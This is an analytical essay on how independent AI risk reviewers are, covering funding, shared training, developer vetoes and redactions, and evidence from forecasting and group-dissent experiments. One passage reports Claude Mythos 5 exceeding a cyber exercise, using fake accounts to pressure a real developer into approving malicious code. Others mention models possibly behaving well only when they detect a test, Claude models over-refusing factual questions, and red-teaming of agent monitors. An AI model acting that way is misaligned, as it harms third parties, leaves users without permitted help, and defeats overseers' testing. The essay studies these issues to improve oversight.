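The institutes had separate staff and partly separate tests, but they shared the model, the access that Anthropic gave them and the limited time before release. This overlap hardly matters for the jailbreaks, because anyone can see that a jailbreak has worked, and one working example proves that the safeguards can fail. It matters much more when two testers agree that a model can't do something, because both may underestimate the model if neither has had time to find the best way of using it.

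In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but thought OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, refusing up to 70% of the time on some tests. This avoided errors but made the models less useful.

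Each company designed, ran and scored its own tests, but depended on the other to provide access to its models and relax some of the safeguards around them. The companies probably also shared many ideas about what to look for, because their safety researchers belong to the same field. A rival's tests are valuable partly because the developer hasn't used them to correct the model. A model can do well on its own developer's tests simply because the developer has fixed everything those tests detect. A competitor also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, although two companies about to publish results on each other have some reason to be polite.

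In 2026, a test by the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, gave Anthropic new evidence. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access switched on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

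The institute reported this in August, and it and Anthropic published separate analyses in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models could have recognised that they were being tested.

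This time the institute produced the original evidence and the developer reviewed it second. Both analyses drew on the same attempts, so their agreement about what Mythos 5 did is partly a second reading of the same evidence. The disagreement about newer models matters more for judging future risk, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave badly in real use. Rereading the same transcripts is unlikely to settle that disagreement, and someone would have to run a test that the newer models could not tell from real work.

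## Shared workplaces, norms and forecasts

A reviewer can collect its own evidence and still repeat the developer's mistakes if its staff and the developer's staff learned the subject from the same people. Nobody has measured how much background AI risk reviewers share, but METR has disclosed that its staff have social ties to AI companies. Some of those companies' employees work in Constellation, the same research centre as METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment.

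Outside reviewers also work with one another. METR's *Updates* lists a project from October 2026 in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Redwood wrote the sharpest criticism of Anthropic's training errors, and METR reviewed the reports on the affected models. A reader can still learn from both, but shouldn't treat their similar views as independent.

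### Who pays the reviewers

METR has not accepted money from AI companies. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which companies charge), and uses the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect.

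Apollo Research, which tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, instead asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars fees that depend on the result and excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. Apollo wants evaluation to become an established industry with paying clients. Payment gives an evaluator a reason to keep its clients happy, though an unpaid evaluator that depends on free access to models has a similar, weaker reason.

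Anthropic will pay Accenture too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what embedded evaluators should be allowed to see.

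### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR can't do that job.

The most serious concern is personal relationships. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and a similar history between the accountant's managers and the client's managers would also matter. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail this test.

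Gyges then turns to METR's funding ties. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the people involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof. For comparison, METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

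The remaining objections concern size and power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR also has no legal authority, so Anthropic can ask it to leave. Others have raised milder doubts. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's arrangements will produce meaningful oversight.

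METR's published policies partly address this. They rule out the most direct payments and commit METR to disclosing any remaining conflicts. In October, Anthropic also published criteria for its evaluators, which include expertise in how evaluations go wrong, no equity in the company, and no financial or operational dependence on it. The last criterion is hard for METR to meet because it uses free models for its everyday research and so depends on the companies that supply them. But several companies supply METR, so losing one would hurt less than losing a sole supplier. The ban on employees' donations doesn't address Gyges's main complaint about money, which concerns Anthropic's investors and a chain of foundations.

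METR's record is a better answer to the suspicion that it is only protecting its friends. In its May review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Two months earlier, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced. METR would have had little reason to publish either result if the suspicion were right.

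Gyges is right that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But the claim that METR is no meaningful check goes too far, since METR is willing to criticise Anthropic. That willingness does not show, however, that METR would notice a problem that both its own staff and Anthropic's have learned to overlook.

### Favouring friends and sharing their mistakes

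Suppose a reviewer finds that a company's monitors ignore very short tasks, but plays this down because a friend built them. Her incentives have biased her review. Now suppose instead that she and her friend both learned from the same teachers that short tasks are harmless. She would pass any conflict-of-interest check but still miss the fault, even at a company where she knew nobody.

Incentives like those Gyges describes mostly push reviewers towards reassurance about one particular company. Shared training can push either way, since a community that formed around the fear of an AI catastrophe might exaggerate some dangers and overlook others. If both effects occur, they could partly cancel out, leaving a reviewer who looks balanced but is right only by luck.

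Comparing a reviewer's work on different companies would help to separate the effects of incentives and training. Incentives would be the more likely cause if METR were lenient with Anthropic but strict with companies where its staff had no friends, and training would be more likely if it made the same mistakes everywhere. METR has reported new vulnerabilities in monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is only weak evidence against favouritism, because the two exercises were short and examined different systems, and METR staff may have friends at both companies.

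The remedies also differ. Recusal and independent funding reduce the bias from incentives but don't change the reviewers' training. Hiring someone from another profession may add different training without reducing the bias from incentives. For example, Anthropic expects Accenture to contribute knowledge of how businesses use AI, which the nonprofits have less of, but Accenture also has much more money at stake than they do.

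A less skilled outsider can be the better second reviewer. In the earlier example, each reviewer misses 30% of dangerous models, including 20 percentage points from a fault they share, so two of them together miss about 21%. If the second reviewer is instead a consultant who misses 45%, but whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, together they miss 13.5%. It is unclear whether Accenture's staff are that different from other reviewers, because the team comes from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and may include people who trained alongside them.

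### What a veto does to the evidence

If a developer can block a review, published agreement may be less trustworthy, depending largely on whether outsiders know that the review exists.

The reviewer in the earlier worked example says "low" about 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, and one model in ten is dangerous. Suppose the developer uses a veto to block every "high" but never a "low", and everyone knows that the review has begun. A published "low" is as informative as it would be without the veto, because the veto doesn't change how often safe or dangerous models receive one. It still lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 3.4%. If nothing is published, readers can infer that the reviewer said "high", which raises the chance of danger to 61%.

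In practice, reviews also go unpublished because people fall ill or projects change. If that happens to one review in ten, whatever the verdict, a missing review raises the chance of danger to only 36%. A published "low" is still as strong evidence as before.

Now suppose the developer can start reviews without telling anyone. It asks five reviewers, whose errors are independent, and publishes a single "low" verdict if it gets any. If the model is dangerous, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five will say "low", so the published verdict is almost worthless as evidence. A reader who believes there was only one review will be far too confident.

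| What the reader sees | Chance of danger |
|---|---|
| One "low", from a review known to have begun | 3.4% |
| Silence, when only a veto can cause it | 61% |
| Silence, when one review in ten also fails for other reasons | 36% |
| One "low", picked from five reviews begun in private | 8.5% |

When developers drop reviews without publishing them, the reviewer's public track record also becomes misleading. This reviewer would say "high" about 11.5% of models. If developers dropped all of those reviews, the public would see perfect agreement and might mistakenly conclude that the reviewer approves everything or that developers are never wrong.

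All of this assumes that the veto doesn't change what reviewers write. If a reviewer changes one in five "high" ratings to "low" so that the work can be published, the chance of danger after a published "low" is 4.8% instead of 3.4%, even when everyone knows the review began. The power to end a reviewer's access could also lead reviewers to soften their ratings, even if no one uses it.

METR's confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to know which evaluations have begun. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are evaluating and when, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules sensibly protect companies from leaks, but an evaluation could end without the public learning that it had started. METR's list of publications has five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports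 between October 2025 and November 2026, but it doesn't show how many others began. METR could fix this by announcing the number of reviews under way, without naming the models, and later accounting for each one.

### METR's changing terms

METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude gave outsiders no way to interpret silence. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR explains that nondisclosure agreements covered this work, and that it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It asked people not to call the work an audit. The terms have improved since then, as the reviews from October 2025 and November 2026 show:

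| | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | Informal understanding that Anthropic would not use its check to approve them | METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk |
| Details | Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information | Anthropic could redact anything not already public |
| Changes Anthropic made | None | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from its main assessment |
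| What METR could disclose about redactions | Its opinion of the redactions in Anthropic's own report | Whether Anthropic had redacted METR's work, and whether findings depended on what it removed |

An informal understanding gives weak protection, because Anthropic could have broken it without breaching a contract. But in 2025 METR reported that the process had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone. It had also compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report and judged the cuts small and reasonable. METR asked for a summary of the evidence behind one group of cuts, and Anthropic added more detail to the public version.

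Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions under the October 2026 arrangements. If this holds, the public should hear those conclusions even if Anthropic dislikes them. Because the arrangement is public, people would also notice if METR stopped publishing or left. That partly answers Gyges's point that Anthropic can end the arrangement when it chooses, although it would be up to the public to object.

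A company with a right to redact can remove the reasons for a reviewer's verdict without changing the verdict. If METR and Anthropic both misinterpreted the evidence redacted from the November assessment, readers probably wouldn't catch the mistake. Redactions can also bias the evidence that is published. The redactions METR describes covered information that could help Anthropic's competitors, and evidence that research is speeding up is especially likely to contain such information. The public evidence may therefore make the acceleration look less certain than it did to METR.

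METR's right to say when a finding depends on redacted evidence reduces this problem, because readers at least know where they are relying on its judgment. METR also used that right in its review of the August report. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would be a further safeguard, because if METR can't publish a result, another team could at least repeat the test to find out whether the result was a fluke.

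### Specialists and general forecasters

Unlike these disclosures, forecasts can be used to measure how often people with a common background make the same mistakes, because many forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting world events, and 80 specialists in AI, biological, nuclear and other catastrophic risks. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and then debated them in mixed teams.

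On AI, the typical specialist was far more worried than the typical superforecaster:

| AI-caused event by 2100 | AI specialists (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of argument did little to close the gap. Both groups had heard the other side's reasons and had incentives to be persuasive, but few people changed their minds much. (The institute later brought committed members of each camp together in an adversarial collaboration to find out why.)

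The medians for extinction differ by a factor of nearly eight. If the evidence supports some particular probability, at least one median must be too high or too low by a factor of about 2.8 or more. At least half of the group with that median therefore erred in the same direction, and a poll of that group alone would have made its view look well supported. The same could happen when every reviewer of a risk report comes from one community.

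The tournament doesn't show which group was wrong, or that training caused the difference between them. The organisers found specialists partly by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, and people who take jobs there are often worried already. A shared outlook may have led them to the field instead of coming from it. The effect on a reader of risk reviews is much the same either way, but the cause matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, since retraining people won't help if the cause is who chooses to join.

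### Both groups expected slower progress

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared the tournament's short-run forecasts with actual outcomes. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the result that AI systems achieved.

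| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists and generalists disagreed strongly about catastrophe, but their forecasts of capabilities were wrong in the same direction. Adding generalists to check the specialists would have made the combined forecast worse, because the generalists were further off.

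Better language models improved all four scores, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones. Multiplying the specialists' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four results would happen, but this is wrong for the same reason as multiplying reviewers' error rates: it ignores common causes. Some of the error may also have been bad luck, since events that a reasonable forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen about one time in five.

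The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that their fears are justified either. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and how much long-run risk they expected. Someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether a capable model will try to do harm.

A newer project, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly collects forecasts about AI from more than 300 specialists, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. The first results, published in November 2025, showed few differences between specialists and superforecasters, and where they differed, the specialists tended to expect faster progress. The forecasts of the four professions did not differ systematically. This could mean that the evidence had become clearer, or that everyone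 was reading the same news. Either way, a developer that adds an economist to a panel of computer scientists shouldn't assume that their forecasts will have independent errors.

### From forecasters to reviewers

Most participants in the tournament used public information to predict the progress of a whole technology years ahead. Professional reviewers such as METR's staff instead spend weeks on particular models, see private evidence and can question the people who built them. They should make fewer mistakes than forecasters do, but we can't estimate from the tournament how many of their mistakes Anthropic would share.

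Still, risk reviews contain forecasts. The employees in Anthropic's survey had to judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher within three months, and METR relied partly on experience with earlier models when it accepted that Opus 4 posed little risk. If everyone involved expects the next model to resemble the last, they could all be late to notice a jump in capabilities. The tournament makes that a realistic worry and suggests that reviewers from other fields could be late too.

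Reviewers could find out how much this affects them by writing down predictions before a model's test results arrive. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform, to improve its expectations and reveal surprises. If METR and the internal team separately recorded predictions for the same tests, a researcher could see within months whether both tended to err in the same direction. This would take many predictions, because even with 40 unrelated ones, a measured correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers' errors would be consistent with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.7. If the 40 predictions were about similar tests, the range would be wider.

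## Trials of structured dissent

Reviewers from another field can correct a shared mistake only if they bring up what they know that the others don't. Groups are bad at getting their members to do this. Psychologists have tested several remedies, and most involve structured dissent. This is a procedure that assigns people to argue against the leading conclusion or protects people who do.

### Why groups discuss what everyone knows

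In a discussion among three people, a fact they all know is more likely to come up than a fact only one of them knows, because any of the three can mention it. If each person mentions 30% of what they know, the shared fact comes up 66% of the time and the unshared one 30%. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave an example of how this could mislead a group. Three members, X, Y and Z, have to choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all eleven are equally persuasive.

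| | X knows | Y knows | Z knows | The group knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for A | a1, a2, a3 | a1, a4, a5 | a1, a6, a7 | 7 |
| Facts for B | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 4 |

Each person knows three facts for A and four for B, so all three will probably start out preferring B. If they told each other everything, they would have seven facts for A and four for B. But if each mentions a random 30% of what they know, an average discussion includes about 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B. If each mentions half, the averages are 3.9 for A and 3.5 for B, but people who prefer B may leave out some of the facts for A.

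Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. AI risk reviewers could face one if they had all read the same reassuring test results, but one reviewer had also seen a worrying log and another had heard an engineer's doubts.

### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus tested this with 228 students, who met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Eight were favourable for Candidate A, and four for each of the other two. Each candidate also had four unfavourable facts, and the rest were neutral.

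In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read only two of A's favourable facts but all four unfavourable ones, though the members together had every fact. In some of these groups, every member's description made B look best. In the rest, half the members read descriptions that favoured B and half read descriptions that favoured C, which the researchers hoped would start a useful argument.

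The students privately recorded their preferences, handed back the descriptions and wrote down what they remembered. They then discussed the candidates until they chose one. The researchers had warned everyone that other members might know different things.

| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
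| A part that favoured B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Parts that favoured B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion strengthened whatever view was already popular. That helped the students who had read everything, but not the others. When the facts were divided, discussion left students remembering more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but no more of the bad points that only one member knew. Only seven of the 38 groups with divided facts chose A, and in all seven at least two members had preferred A from the start.

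In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

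Poor memory may explain much of this. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment in which participants' pay gave them all the same goal, yet most groups still chose badly. When someone misremembered a fact that everyone had read, another member usually corrected it, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one member had read. AI risk reviewers can look things up, so poor memory should affect them less.

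Reviewers are more exposed to a different problem, which is that people interpret new facts in light of the preference they already have. Experiments suggest that this alone would make almost half of groups fail even if every fact were shared. A reviewer who starts from the developer's "low" risk rating could hear about a worrying log and find a reason to dismiss it.

Conflicts of interest can also make people keep facts to themselves. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compared discussion groups with information markets, in which people trade on what they think the answer is. The markets did better than the groups only when participants had conflicts of interest. A developer and its reviewers have somewhat different interests, so a friendly discussion may be a poor way to bring out what each side knows. But a market on whether a model is dangerous would be hard to run, because paying the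 winners requires knowing the answer, which nobody may ever learn.

### Assigning someone to disagree

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup has the job of criticising the group's favoured plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also propose a rival plan based on different assumptions, and the group debates both.

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared these methods with groups of business students working on a strategy problem. Groups using either method made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus, and were better at identifying the assumptions behind them. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

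Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either form of dissent did better than their members' average, while the consensus groups did not. This is a modest standard, because a group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one. Performance was judged by ratings of the groups' proposals, since a strategy exercise has no answer key.

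Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that such techniques also give a discussion more structure, which could improve decisions even without the disagreement.

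*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports a trial with a known best option. Groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when a group needs help most.

Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that an advocacy procedure led groups to discuss more information, both shared and unshared. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite several hidden-profile studies in which more intensive discussion alone did not significantly improve decisions. A long list of comments on a risk report is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested its conclusion well.

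### Critics who mean what they say

A devil's advocate may not believe her objections. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth described two experiments on whether this matters. In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low amount and saw two others agree. The fourth person either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high amount, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

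The researchers scripted the messages so that both kinds of dissenter used identical arguments. Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own position.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested three kinds of devil's advocate in groups discussing a management problem. Participants either knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned argument, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she believed. No kind of advocate helped participants think of more or better solutions than the others did. Sincere dissent worked better than all three, even though the dissenter used the same words as the advocates.

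These experiments counted participants' thoughts and judged their solutions, but they didn't measure whether sincere dissent leads to better decisions, as Nemeth concludes it does. Someone can think of many good solutions and still choose the wrong one, and the compensation case had no correct amount to find.

One possible reason for the difference is that there is no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part. Another, from Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, is that a devil's advocate gains little by winning and so often doesn't argue very hard. The second can't explain Nemeth's results, because her dissenters followed a script, but it could matter a great deal in a real company.

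Like a devil's advocate, Anthropic's internal review team has a standing assignment to criticise. But its members can be persuaded, and they give their own verdict at the end, so the experiments probably exaggerate how easily colleagues would dismiss their objections. Business Standard recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. For a risk report, that might mean asking a security engineer to judge the monitoring rather than a generalist to attack the whole document.

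The two kinds of dissent can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes three-person groups that repeatedly divided money between two options. The groups were less prone to keep backing a losing option when members started with different preferences and one of them also acted as devil's advocate.

### Disagreement when nobody is right

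Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether dissenters help a group when they are wrong as well as when they are right. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, C, had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad.

When the researchers divided the facts, each student saw three good and three bad points about C, and four good and two bad points about every other candidate. The researchers first asked the students for their private preferences, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Everyone knew that one candidate was clearly best and that the group had to find out which.

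| Information and first preferences | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| Facts divided, everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Facts divided, members disagreed and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Facts divided, members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |

This is better evidence than Nemeth's that dissent improves decisions, because the experiment had a right answer. Groups with dissent talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups without it, and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. Their discussions were also less biased toward facts that everyone knew or that supported their first choices. Even when nobody had initially preferred C, the extra discussion brought out more about C. Groups with three different preferences did no better than those split two to one.

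The rise from 7% to 26% only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, so its size is uncertain. The 62% may also partly reflect ability, since the students who picked C from partial information could have been better at the task. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it helps to explain why disagreement didn't help in 1985. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, but the members' preferences matched the plan in at most 15 of the 57 groups.

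About three in four groups with wrong dissenters still chose the wrong pilot. The 7% figure is more worrying for AI risk reviews, because reviewers who have all read the developer's conclusion may start out agreeing with it. A developer could copy the researchers' method by collecting reviewers' first opinions privately, then asking those who disagree to work through the evidence together.

### Team B

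In 1976 the US government tried structured dissent on a much more important question. Critics had for years accused the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) of underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. George H. W. Bush, then its director, allowed panels of outsiders to examine the same intelligence as the agency's analysts and write competing assessments. The best known panel, usually called Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what Soviet leaders wanted to achieve with their forces.

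The organisers deliberately chose members for Team B who already considered the Soviet threat more serious than most intelligence analysts did. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It also made some reasonable criticisms, for instance that the analysts too readily assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did.

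But Team B also made large mistakes. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as it had. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway, which meant that no search could have reassured the panel.

A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own estimates had repeatedly overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces were modernising between 1974 and 1986. If the review was right, adding pessimists pushed the government further towards overestimating that pace.

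Team B's members were sincere, capable and highly motivated, as the laboratory experiments suggest dissenters should be. But anyone who knew how the organisers had chosen them could have predicted their conclusion. They would probably have reached it whether or not the threat was growing, so the government learned very little from it. Their specific criticisms were more useful because other analysts could check them.

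Choosing reviewers because they are worried about AI, or because they are relaxed about it, creates the same problem. It would help to have sincere critics on both sides and to have each say beforehand what evidence would change their mind.

### Sceptics and worriers about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in 2023, after specialists and superforecasters finished its forecasting tournament still far apart on AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

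Over several weeks, the participants read background material, discussed each other's arguments and made forecasts. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk by 2100. The worried participants and the sceptics did not move much towards each other. By the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%.

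One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Yet the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them.

Much of the disagreement was about the longer term. The sceptics expected powerful AI to take longer to arrive and society to have more time to adapt. The two sides also differed over how far to trust theoretical arguments about something that has never happened. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

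The collaboration had only 22 participants, so it can't show how common each view is, and it couldn't settle who was right. But its failure to produce agreement counts against the idea that the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's best arguments. It also makes agreement between such people more informative when it happens. If a committed sceptic and a committed worrier both accepted a developer's claim that its monitors would catch sabotage, that would be much better evidence for the claim than acceptance by two people who had expected to believe it.

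### Opponents who can check the facts

An opponent's failure to find a flaw in a safety argument should reassure readers more if she was likely to find one that existed. Suppose one safety argument in five has a serious flaw, which a capable and motivated opponent would find 60% of the time and an indifferent one 10% of the time. If the capable opponent finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to about 9%, but if the indifferent one finds nothing, it falls only to about 18%.

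The opponent also has to be willing to concede. If her job is to object whatever she reads, her opposition is no more informative than the agreement of a reviewer who always follows the others, and readers have to judge each objection for themselves. A developer can help them by publishing the objections with its answers, and by disclosing how much time the opponent had and what she could examine.

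Those figures apply only to flaws she has some chance of finding. If she has only the report, she can't disprove a false number in it, however motivated she is. The students in the pilot experiment didn't have this problem, because every fact they received was true and their group always had enough facts to find the best candidate.

AI risk reviewers often miss problems that their shared documents don't reveal, as METR missed a training error when it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6. A harsher critic with the same documents would probably have missed the error too. Someone could have found it by checking what the scoring code received, even with no wish to disagree.

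## Trials of blinding, separate evidence and auditor assignment

Besides structured dissent, which changes how reviewers argue, there are designs that change what reviewers know when they reach a verdict, who hires them, or where their evidence comes from. Most trials of these designs come from medicine, forecasting and pollution control, where researchers can often find out later whether a judgment was right.

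### Studying the evidence before the answer

The FBI examiners who wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint reasoned backwards from his print to the one found in Madrid. Linear sequential unmasking, a procedure for forensic laboratories, aims to prevent this by controlling the order in which examiners see things:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, and records its features and how confident she is about them.
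2. She then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. She can revise her original analysis only within set limits, and she documents every change.

The suspect's print might draw a fingerprint examiner's attention to a real feature that she had missed, so a ban on all changes to her initial analysis could make her less accurate. A record of the changes lets others see what she thought before the comparison. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes this record as a way to ensure transparency.

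An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. Experts see only what is relevant to their task, starting with whatever is most objective and least likely to bias them. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. A reviewer of an AI risk report could read test transcripts and monitoring records before the developer's interpretation of them, and leave the risk rating until last.

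Researchers have documented confirmation bias in forensic science much better than the remedy for it. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies showing the influence of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved towards a linear approach partly in response to the Mayfield inquiry. But there seems to be no published trial of whether sequential unmasking makes examiners more accurate. When CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, reported on a worksheet for the expanded version of sequential unmasking, the worksheet's developers were still looking for laboratories to test it.

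### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Medicine offers better evidence that seeing an earlier verdict matters. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a team led by Joann Elmore asked 149 specialists to diagnose 18 skin biopsies each, then to diagnose the same biopsies again at least a year later. The second time, the researchers showed them a colleague's diagnosis for a random selection of the biopsies. This diagnosis was always either more severe or less severe than the specialist's own earlier one.

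Specialists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 52% more likely to raise the severity of their own than when they saw no diagnosis, and those who saw a less severe one were 38% more likely to lower it. The pattern was similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all.

MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that seeing a more severe diagnosis almost doubled the chance that a specialist whose original diagnosis had been correct would switch to a more severe, and therefore wrong, one.

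The trial is good evidence that a second opinion is less independent if the doctor has seen the first, even if she believes she can ignore it. It does not show that doctors are less accurate overall when they see a colleague's opinion, because every diagnosis they saw conflicted with their own. In ordinary practice, many would agree with the doctor's own diagnosis, and some would correct a mistake.

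### Blinded readings of mammograms

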